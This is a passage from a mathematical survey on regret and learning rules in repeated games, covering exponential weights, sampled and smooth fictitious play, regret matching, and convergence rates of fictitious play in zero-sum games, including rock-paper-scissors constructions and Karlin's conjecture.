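| 0.01 | 69.3 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 69.6 | 12.7 |
| 0.0235 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 58.9 | 29.7 | 29.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 125 | 131.9 | 7.2 | 125.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1,250 | 1,250.7 | 1.0 | 1,224.7 |
| Infinite (fictitious play) | 0 | Infinite | No bound | 0.5 | About 5,000 |

The best learning rate $\eta$ is $\sqrt{8(\ln K)/T}$, here about 0.0235, which limits the total regret to about 59, or 0.006 per stage. Raising $\eta$ further loses more through discretisation than it gains, and as $\eta \to \infty$ the rule becomes fictitious play.

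Both parts of the bound describe actual losses. When the payoffs are constant, a cautious player settles slowly on the better action and loses about $(\ln 2)/\eta$ in the meantime. When the payoffs alternate, the action about to pay 0 always leads by 1/2, so the player chooses it slightly too often and earns $1/(1+e^{\eta/2})$ per stage. For small $\eta$, this is about $\eta/8$ less than the 1/2 that a fixed action would average. Hartline uses the same two sequences to explain the choice of learning rate, since a low rate protects against noise and a high one finds a good action sooner.

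The best rate depends on $T$, which a player may not know in advance. The player can use the "doubling trick", dividing time into blocks of exponentially increasing length and restarting with a suitable rate in each. Kwon and Mertikopoulos instead let the rate fall gradually and obtain an average regret of order $1/\sqrt n$ without restarting. For exponential weights, the proof above still works if the rate falls over time. The continuous-time part then uses the final rate, and the discretisation error is one eighth of the sum of the rates. With $\eta_t=2\sqrt{(\ln K)/t}$ at stage $t$, the two parts add up to at most $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, which is 83 in the example. Not knowing $T$ raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* reports the same factor for its own bounds.

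### How fast the smoothing may vanish

To remove the remaining regret of smooth fictitious play, the player has to let the smoothing vanish over time, but not too fast. For the logit reply, the two-part bound explains why Faure and Benaïm let $\beta_n=1/\varepsilon_n$ grow no faster than $n^\nu$ for some $\nu<1$. Smoothing with $\beta_n=n^\nu$ is the same as exponential weights with a learning rate of $n^{\nu-1}$. The average regret after $n$ stages is then at most about

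$$\frac{\ln K}{n^{\nu}}+\frac{1}{8\nu\,n^{1-\nu}} .$$

Both parts vanish when $\nu$ is between 0 and 1, and $\nu=1/2$ gives the fastest decrease, of order $1/\sqrt n$. When $\nu=1$, the learning rate stays at 1 and the discretisation error stays at 1/8 per stage. The regret of 0.122 in Faure and Benaïm's example with $\beta_n=n$ is almost as large as the bound permits.

Faure and Benaïm's theorem covers many smoothed replies besides the logit, and its proof uses differential inclusions. The limit-set theorem of 2005 does not apply directly, because the set of allowed velocities now changes with time. The reply also becomes steeper near a tie as $\beta_n$ grows, so a discrete path and a nearby continuous solution can separate more quickly. Faure and Benaïm therefore compare the two over shorter and shorter windows of logarithmic time, the $k$-th of length $1/(\nu k)$. In each window the steeper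 reply multiplies the errors by at most a fixed factor, and the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The total length of the windows is still infinite, so the initial regret decays to zero. The error estimate holds only if $\nu<1$.

### Replying to a random sample of the past

The player can also randomise the record of past play and then choose an exact best reply to it. Hannan's 1957 rule, which computer scientists call "follow the perturbed leader", adds random numbers to the cumulative payoffs and picks the action with the highest total. Hartline presents a version in which each action starts with an imaginary payoff, equal to the number of tails before a coin first lands heads. If heads has a small probability $\varepsilon$, the imaginary payoffs are usually large and far apart. The leader before a stage is then still the leader afterwards with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,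 so playing the leader from before the stage instead of the one after it loses at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the payoff. Exponential weights is also a rule of this type, with random numbers drawn from a Gumbel distribution.

Li and Tewari studied an even simpler rule, sampled fictitious play. At every stage, the player tosses a fair coin for each past stage, keeps the stages whose coins land heads, and plays a best reply to the opponent's moves in those stages, breaking ties at random. The rule has no learning rate or smoothing parameter, and it can use the same best-reply program as ordinary fictitious play.

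The sampling works like Hannan's random numbers. Doubling all the sampled totals does not change which is highest, and the doubled total of action $i$ is

$$\sum_{m}u_i(m)+\sum_{m}\sigma_m\,u_i(m),$$

where $u_i(m)$ is its payoff at stage $m$ and $\sigma_m$ is $+1$ for a stage in the sample and $-1$ for one left out. The first sum is the ordinary cumulative payoff, and the second is a random perturbation that typically grows like $\sqrt n$.

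To bound the regret, Li and Tewari bound the probability that one more stage changes the player's choice between two actions. That can happen only if the random sum lies in a short interval around the point of a tie. Paul Erdős proved that if each of the $n$ terms in a sum with random signs has size at least 1, the sum lands in any given interval of fixed length with probability at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. Adding these probabilities over $T$ stages gives a bound of order $\sqrt T$. Because some payoff differences may be very small, Li and Tewari group the stages by the size of the difference and treat each group separately, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{\log\log T}$.

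The average regret is therefore nearly as small as possible for a large number of stages, but the bound grows with the square of the number of actions $K$, whereas the bound for exponential weights grows only like $\sqrt{\ln K}$. Li and Tewari include an example by Manfred Warmuth in which a player with $K$ actions has an expected regret proportional to $K$ after $2K$ stages, so sampling does seem to do worse when there are many actions. The constants in their bound are also large, so with two actions it improves on the largest possible regret only after about 240,000 stages.

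### Why the randomness must be fresh

Sampled fictitious play is Hannan consistent only if the player draws a new sample at every stage. If the player instead tosses a coin once for each stage to decide whether it enters the sample, and never changes the result, the probabilities of the player's actions at each stage are the same as with fresh samples. The expected regret is therefore also the same when the payoffs are fixed in advance, but an opponent who reacts to the player's past actions can cause much more regret.

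In Li and Tewari's two-action counterexample, both actions pay 0 on odd stages, so including those stages in the sample has no effect. The player therefore repeats its action on the following even stage. The opponent, who has just seen that action, makes it pay 0 and the other almost 1. The player's expected total payoff never exceeds 2, while the better fixed action earns at least 0.225 per stage.

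Successive choices can also be too closely linked even when the player draws new random numbers. For games with very many actions, Benaïm and colleagues suggest a substitute for the logit reply that takes less computation. The player picks a neighbouring action at random. If its expected payoff is at least as high as that of the current action, the player moves to it, and otherwise the player moves with a probability that falls exponentially with the payoff difference. The formula also corrects for actions having different numbers of neighbours. If the belief stayed fixed, the long-run frequencies would equal the logit probabilities, and they state that the rule keeps regret below any chosen level.

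Matching pennies is a counterexample to this. Suppose a player who earns 1 for a match opens with tails, while the opponent alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. After stage 1, heads has the higher expected payoff, so the player switches to heads as the opponent switches to tails. After stage 2, heads and tails have equal expected payoffs, and the rule again makes the player switch with certainty. These two steps repeat forever, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, so the player never matches and the regret tends to 1/2. With the logit reply, each draw is independent of the previous one, and the player would match about half the time.

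### Rules based on regret

The rules in Hart and Mas-Colell's 2001 paper use the player's regrets instead of best replies. An action has positive regret if always playing it would have earned the player more than they have received. In the best-known rule, regret matching, the player chooses only among actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret.

Suppose that after 20 stages three actions would have earned 10, 9 and 5, and that the player has received 7. The total regrets are 3, 2 and $-2$, so the player chooses the first action with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.4 and the third not at all. Under fictitious play, the player would choose the first action with certainty.

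The regret vanishes because the player's probabilities balance the expected changes. Let $Q_i$ be the total regret of action $i$ and $Q_i^+$ its positive part. If the next payoffs are $u_i$, then $Q_i$ changes on average by $u_i-\sum_k p_ku_k$. With $p_i$ proportional to $Q_i^+$,

$$\sum_i Q_i^+\Big(u_i-\sum_k p_k u_k\Big)=0 .$$

So at each stage, the sum of the squares of the positive total regrets grows by at most the sum of the squared changes in the regrets. With payoffs between 0 and 1, that is at most $K-1$, since the regret for the action just played does not change. The expected total regret after $n$ stages is therefore at most $\sqrt{(K-1)n}$, which is 100 for two actions and 10,000 stages. This calculation is a special case of Blackwell's theorem on steering average payoffs into a set, which Hart and Mas-Colell used.

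Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that these rules approximate fictitious play. Suppose the player's average payoff is $u$ and the largest average regret is $\delta$. The best action would have earned $u+\delta$ on average. The rules choose only actions with positive regret, which would have earned more than $u$, so every action the player might choose is within $\delta$ of the best reply. In the example, the largest average regret is 0.15, and the second action falls short of the first by only 0.05.

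If both players use rules of this kind, their choices become nearly exact best replies as the regrets vanish, so the limit set of their beliefs is, with probability one, internally chain transitive for continuous fictitious play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this to show that in potential games the beliefs approach connected sets of equilibria on which payoffs are constant, which Hart and Mas-Colell had proved with a much longer argument. They also show that the frequencies of strictly dominated actions tend to zero, which vanishing regret alone does not guarantee, and that in Shapley's game the beliefs have the same two possible limits as in discrete fictitious play. The theorem applies to exponential weights with vanishing smoothing as well, because the mixture as a whole becomes nearly optimal even though the rule gives every action some probability.

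Regret matching differs from discrete fictitious play in the payoffs players get. In the game with payoffs of 1 and $\sqrt2$, two regret-matching players may also have beliefs that stay near the mixed equilibrium for a long time, but they cannot keep miscoordinating, because then their regret would not vanish.

### The replicator dynamic and games with more players

Josef Hofbauer, Sylvain Sorin and Yannick Viossat proved a parallel result in 2009 for the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology. In this model the share $p_i$ of a population that uses action $i$ grows in proportion to its advantage over the average:

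$$\dot p_i=p_i\Big(u_i-\sum_k p_k u_k\Big).$$

If all shares start equal, the solution is $p_i$ proportional to $e^{S_i(t)}$, so the replicator dynamic is exponential weights in continuous time, as Sorin (2021) points out in *Dynamics in Games*. Since $S_i(t)$ is $t$ times the average payoff of action $i$ so far, the shares are also a logit reply to the opponent's time-averaged play, with $\varepsilon=1/t$. This reply becomes nearly a best reply as $t$ grows. The time averages of the two populations therefore follow continuous fictitious play with errors that vanish over time, and their limit set is internally chain transitive, even if the shares never converge.

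In games with three or more players, the regret-based rules remain Hannan consistent, because each player can treat the other players' joint moves as those of a single opponent. Each player's choices also become nearly best replies to the others' joint play. But Viossat and Zapechelnyuk left open where the joint play ends up, because the limit-set theorem requires convex sets. The result for the replicator dynamic has the same restriction, but both results extend to games that are sums of separate two-player games.

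## Zero-sum games from 1951 to 2026: both versions lose their regret, at different speeds

When both players in a zero-sum game follow fictitious play, their regrets tend to zero in both discrete and continuous time. In continuous time, the regrets fall like $1/t$ in every zero-sum game. In discrete time, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that no single negative power of $t$ bounds the regrets in all zero-sum games.

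### Two regrets, one gap

Let $x_n$ and $y_n$ be the frequencies of the row and column players, and let $u_n$ be the average payment to the row player. The row player's regret is $\max_i(Ay_n)_i-u_n$. The column player wants to pay little, so that player's regret is $u_n-\min_j(x_n^{\top}A)_j$. In the sum, the payments cancel:

$$r_n^{\text{row}}+r_n^{\text{col}}=\max_i(Ay_n)_i-\min_j(x_n^{\top}A)_j .$$

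The right-hand side is the duality gap, which depends only on the frequencies, although each regret depends on the joint play. In the game with payoffs 2, 0, 0 and 1, the row player's regret after four stages was 1/2. The column player had lost 1/2 on average and would have lost 1/4 by always playing Right, so that player's regret was 1/4. The two regrets sum to 3/4, the difference between Brown's bounds of 1/4 and 1.

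The identity holds for any two players. Robinson proved in 1951 that when both follow fictitious play, the gap tends to zero in every finite zero-sum game, whatever the starting point and however the players break ties. Since a fictitious player's regret is never negative, both regrets also tend to zero, even though fictitious play is not Hannan consistent.

Robinson's theorem concerns frequencies, so the convergence of average payoffs needs a separate argument. Sorin gives an elementary one that Rivière found in 1997. A player using fictitious play never earns more than the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight, so the average payoff to the row player is at most $\max_i(Ay_n)_i$, which tends to the value of the game by Robinson's theorem. The same argument for the column player shows that this average is at least $\min_j(x_n^{\top}A)_j$, which also tends to the value.

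In this proof, the row player's rule limits how much the row player can win. The column player's rule limits how much the row player can lose, so a fictitious player in a zero-sum game is safe only because the opponent is also a fictitious player.

### Harris's rate in continuous time

By the regret theorem, each player's total regret in continuous time stays at its initial value, $C_1$ for the row player and $C_2$ for the column player, so the gap at time $t$ is exactly $(C_1+C_2)/t$. Harris published this rate in 1998, and Sorin also credits work by Hofbauer from 1995. If the value of the game is $v$, the row player's average payoff lies between $v-C_1/t$ and $v+C_2/t$.

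Sorin points out that the calculation also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem, which states that every finite zero-sum game has a value. The calculation does not assume that a value exists. Since the gap tends to zero along a path of mixed actions, some limit point of the path has a gap of zero, and the two bounds on the value coincide there.

Brown had conjectured the same $1/n$ rate for the discrete procedure. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026), Harris also claimed that discrete play has the same rate as continuous play. A game with three actions refutes this.

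### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is symmetric, so if both players open with the same action and break ties in the same way, they choose the same action at every stage and always draw. An action's score is the total payoff it would have earned against the opponent's past actions. Since each player's actual payoff is 0, each player's total regret equals the highest of the three scores, and the gap is twice that score divided by $t$. Each time both players choose Rock, the score of Paper rises by 1, that of Scissors falls by 1 and that of Rock stays the same. The same pattern holds around the cycle when both choose Paper or Scissors.

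Suppose in continuous time both players open with Rock for one unit of time. The scores of Rock, Paper and Scissors are then 0, 1 and −1. The players switch to Paper, and Scissors catches up with Paper at time 3, when the scores are −2, 1 and 1. They then switch to Scissors, and Rock takes three units to climb from −2 to 1. From then on every run lasts exactly three units, the top score stays at 1, and the gap is $2/t$.

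Discrete players overshoot the ties. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono add a fourth action that both players choose at the first stage and never again. Its payoffs give the other three actions unequal starting scores that rule out ties later. After that, play proceeds in phases. In phase $q$ the players choose Rock $3q+5$ times, Paper $3q+6$ times and Scissors $3q+7$ times. Here is phase 10, leaving out a constant that the first stage adds to all three scores:

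| | Score of Rock | Score of Paper | Score of Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 10 | 11 | −23.67 | 10.67 |
| After 35 stages of Rock | 11 | 11.33 | −24.33 |
| After 36 stages of Paper | −25 | 11.33 | 11.67 |
| After 37 stages of Scissors | 12 | −25.67 | 11.67 |

At each switch the next action is already ahead by 1/3, and this lead is the switching loss. Each phase has three switches, which together raise the top score by 1. The three scores always have the same sum, so as the top score rises the bottom score falls, and the bottom action takes longer to climb back. This makes each run one stage longer than the one before. Phase $q$ takes $9q+18$ stages, so the first $q$ phases take about $9q^2/2$ stages and raise the top score by $q$. The total regret therefore grows like $0.47\sqrt t$, and the gap falls like $1/\sqrt t$.

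The ordinary game without the extra action behaves similarly. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Yuanhao Wang shows that if ties go to the first action on the list, the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 stages and so on through the odd numbers. The first $m$ runs therefore take exactly $m^2$ stages, after which the top score is about $2m/3$:

| Time | Discrete runs completed | Discrete top score | Discrete gap | Continuous runs completed | Continuous gap |
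|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 0.14 | 34 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 67 | 0.013 | 3,334 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 667 | 0.0013 | 333,334 | 0.000002 |

The continuous players switch far more often than the discrete ones, but only at exact ties, so they lose nothing. Two out of every three discrete switches add 1 to the total regret.

*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) extended the $1/\sqrt t$ rate to versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions, in which each action beats one neighbour and loses to the other, for stakes that may differ. The result requires the players to start alike but lets them break ties in any way. The proof treats the top score as an energy. In continuous time, the vector of scores moves along a surface of constant energy. A discrete step moves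 in a straight line, so it lands on or outside that surface.

### Robinson's bound and Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's proof removes one row or column of the game at a time. Unrolling this induction gives a rate for a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns:

$$\text{gap}=O\big(t^{-1/(m+n-2)}\big).$$

With two actions per player, this bound is $1/\sqrt t$. With ten, it is $t^{-1/18}$, so halving the gap could take about 262,000 times as many stages.

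In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap falls like $1/\sqrt t$ in all zero-sum games. Two players who use rules such as exponential weights achieve this rate, and simulations of fictitious play usually show it. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) disproved the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, using a game with $n$ actions in which the gap can fall as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$.

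In their game, the column player pays 1 if the two actions match and nothing otherwise. The row player therefore chooses the column player's most frequent action, and the column player chooses the row player's least frequent one. If each player has two actions and ties are broken in whichever way makes the gap largest afterwards, the two total regrets add up to $2k-1$, or about $\sqrt t$, after $t=2k(2k-1)$ stages.

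With three actions, slow play of the two-action game occurs within a longer cycle. Suppose the row player has used all three rows equally often and the column player has used column 3 most.

1. The row player keeps choosing row 3. The column player avoids it and chooses columns 1 and 2 until all three columns are level.
2. Row 3 is now the most frequent row, so the column player stays with columns 1 and 2. The row player is indifferent and breaks the tie in favour of rows 1 and 2.
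3. The two players play the slow two-action game on these actions until rows 1 and 2 have caught up with row 3. The regret from this inner game adds to the regret they already had, and the cycle starts again.

Repeating the construction with more actions gives the rate $t^{-1/n}$. The construction works only if ties occur at the right moments and players keep changing how they break them. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguished two forms of Karlin's conjecture. The strong form, which they had refuted, allows any tie-breaking. In the weak form, players break ties by a fixed order or at random.

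The weak form holds for the game used in the 2014 counterexample if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. Under that condition, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved a $1/\sqrt t$ rate in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* for any game whose payoffs are positive for matching actions, though not necessarily equal, and zero otherwise. Each pair of phases in the play adds at most a constant to the sum of the players' total regrets and lasts at least as many stages as the size of that sum, so a total regret of $s$ takes about $s^2$ stages to build up, as in rock-paper-scissors. They also proved that the gap falls no faster than $1/\sqrt t$ when the matching payoffs are equal. They considered the play in the 2014 counterexample "by no means natural" and expected the $1/\sqrt t$ rate to hold in general when players have a fixed way of breaking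 ties.

### Slow games without ties

Wang refuted the weak form in 2025 with a game in which each player has ten actions. No ties occur after the first stage, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't matter, and the gap falls like $t^{-1/3}$. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting scores. The players spend a long time in one copy while the scores of the next copy rise, until they switch to it. The payoffs between copies cancel the progress made within each one, so regret grows as if the players started rock-paper-scissors afresh on each visit.

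In a 2026 paper, Abernethy and colleagues construct a game for every whole number $k\ge2$ in which the gap falls like $t^{-1/k}$. Each player has $(k+1)^2-5$ actions, and every best reply after the first stage is unique. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and a formal proof in the proof checker Lean confirms it.

The construction exploits how regret builds up fastest in the early phases of rock-paper-scissors, since phase $q$ takes $9q+18$ stages to add 1 to the top score. Players would converge more slowly if they could return to early phases while keeping the regret they already had. They can do this because best replies depend only on the differences between scores.

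In the step from $k=2$ to $k=3$, play proceeds in rounds, and round $q$ consists of phases $q$ to $2q-1$ of rock-paper-scissors. Round 10, for example, covers phases 10 to 19, which take 1,485 stages and raise the top score by 10. Seven new actions then restore the differences between the Rock, Paper and Scissors scores to those at the start of phase 11, with all three scores higher than before. Play resumes from there as round 11 rather than going on to phase 20. A round takes a number of stages proportional to $q^2$, including the reset, and raises the top score by a little more than $q$. After $q$ rounds the top score is therefore of order $q^2$ and the time of order $q^3$, so the gap is of order $1/q$, or $t^{-1/3}$.

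The payoffs are fixed during play, so best replies alone must start the reset at the right moment. One of the new actions triggers it. Against Rock, Paper and Scissors, this action has the same payoffs as Rock, except for 1 less against Paper and 1 more against Scissors. Every phase contains one more stage of Scissors than of Paper, so the action gains 1 on Rock in each phase. Its starting score is set so that it takes the lead at the end of the round's last phase. The players choose it once, which puts the first of six reset actions in the lead. The first three lower the scores of all the older actions, and the other three raise them to their new targets.

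The enlarged game can then take the place of rock-paper-scissors in the next step. Each step from $k$ to $k+1$ adds $2k+3$ actions and gives a top score of order $q^k$ after a time of order $q^{k+1}$:

| $k$ | Actions per player | Rate of the gap | Increase in stages needed to cut the gap to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
| 3 | 11 | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times |
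| 8 | 76 | $t^{-1/8}$ | 100 million times |

In continuous time, the last column would always be 10 times. In logarithmic time $s$, the gap decays like $e^{-s}$ in the continuous version and, in these games, like $e^{-s/k}$ in the discrete version. Averaging over a longer past shrinks the regret equally fast in both versions, but in discrete time new switching losses replace a share $(k-1)/k$ of what averaging removes. This share is one half in rock-paper-scissors and seven eighths in the game with 76 actions.

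So no single exponent $\gamma>0$ gives an upper bound of $t^{-\gamma}$ for all zero-sum games, although Robinson's bound gives a positive exponent for each size of game. Abernethy and colleagues also found a game with seven actions and a rate of $t^{-1/3}$. In their general family, the exponent is about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ actions. They leave open whether games without ties can be as slow as $t^{-c/n}$ for some constant $c$, a rate that would match Robinson's bound up to the constant.

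Games this slow may be rare. Daskalakis and Pan simulated games with random payoffs and saw a rate of about $1/\sqrt t$, and Markakis and Santorinaios report the same rate for ordinary fictitious play, but nobody has proved it for random games. Convergence can also be slow in another sense, even while the gap falls quickly. Daskalakis and Pan cite a result by Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein that in some games neither player uses an action that belongs to an equilibrium until an exponential number of stages has passed.

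### Recovering the continuous rate

Two recent variants of fictitious play aim for the $1/t$ rate in discrete time. In optimistic fictitious play, the player counts the latest stage twice and chooses the row with the highest value of

$$S_n(i)+A_{i\,j_n}.$$

Under the optimistic rule, each player in effect guesses that the opponent will repeat the last action. If the guess is right, the chosen row has the highest total payoff after that stage, and the player's total regret does not rise. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved that both players' total regrets stay bounded in every two-by-two zero-sum game whose only equilibrium uses all the actions, however ties are broken. Earlier proofs of bounded total regret covered smoothed optimistic rules, but they limit how closely the rule may approach an exact best reply.

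The theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors, but the game shows the effect well. If both players open with Rock and break ties in favor of the first action on the list, they play Rock, Paper, Paper, Scissors, Scissors, Rock. All three scores are then back at zero, and the players repeat Paper, Scissors, Rock forever. The top score never rises above 1, whereas under ordinary fictitious play it reaches 67 by stage 10,000. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also ran the variant for 10,000 stages on two games with 15 actions, and the total regret appeared to stay constant. Letting the players take turns, as Brown did, does not have this effect. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that in matching pennies the total regret of alternating players grows at least like $\sqrt t$ from a wide range of starting mixtures.

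Markakis and Santorinaios change the step size instead. Their procedure moves both players towards their best replies by whichever fraction makes the gap smallest, rather than by the fixed fraction $1/(n+1)$. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the gap by $1-\eta$ as long as the best replies stay the same.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from Rock, the first steps are 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the gap falls from 2 to 2/3, 1/3, 2/9 and 1/6. These steps end at the points where continuous players switch actions, at times 3, 6, 9 and 12. Two actions tie at each point, and if the procedure chooses the wrong one, no positive step reduces the gap and the procedure stops. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore impose a smallest step $\delta$, which moves the mixtures past the tie but also limits the final accuracy.

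Their theorem states that the gap falls like $1/(\kappa T)$ over $T$ steps, down to a level of order $\sqrt{\delta/\kappa}$. Here $\kappa$ is based on the ratio of the best replies' lead over the other actions to the size of the gap. The proof needs a lower bound on this ratio at every point the procedure visits, but the paper defines $\kappa$ as the ratio's largest possible value, and near a tie the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero. The evidence for the $1/T$ rate is therefore mainly experimental. In random games with 50 and 500 actions, the gap fell roughly like the number of actions divided by $T$. With 50 actions, reaching a gap of 0.0001 took about 4 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play.

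Both variants concern self-play. The second is a method of computation rather than a rule for one player, because its step size depends on both players' mixtures and best replies. A single player can use optimistic fictitious play, but the rule is deterministic except at ties. As with ordinary fictitious play, an opponent who sets the payoffs and predicts each move can therefore keep that player's average regret at 1/2 or more with two actions.
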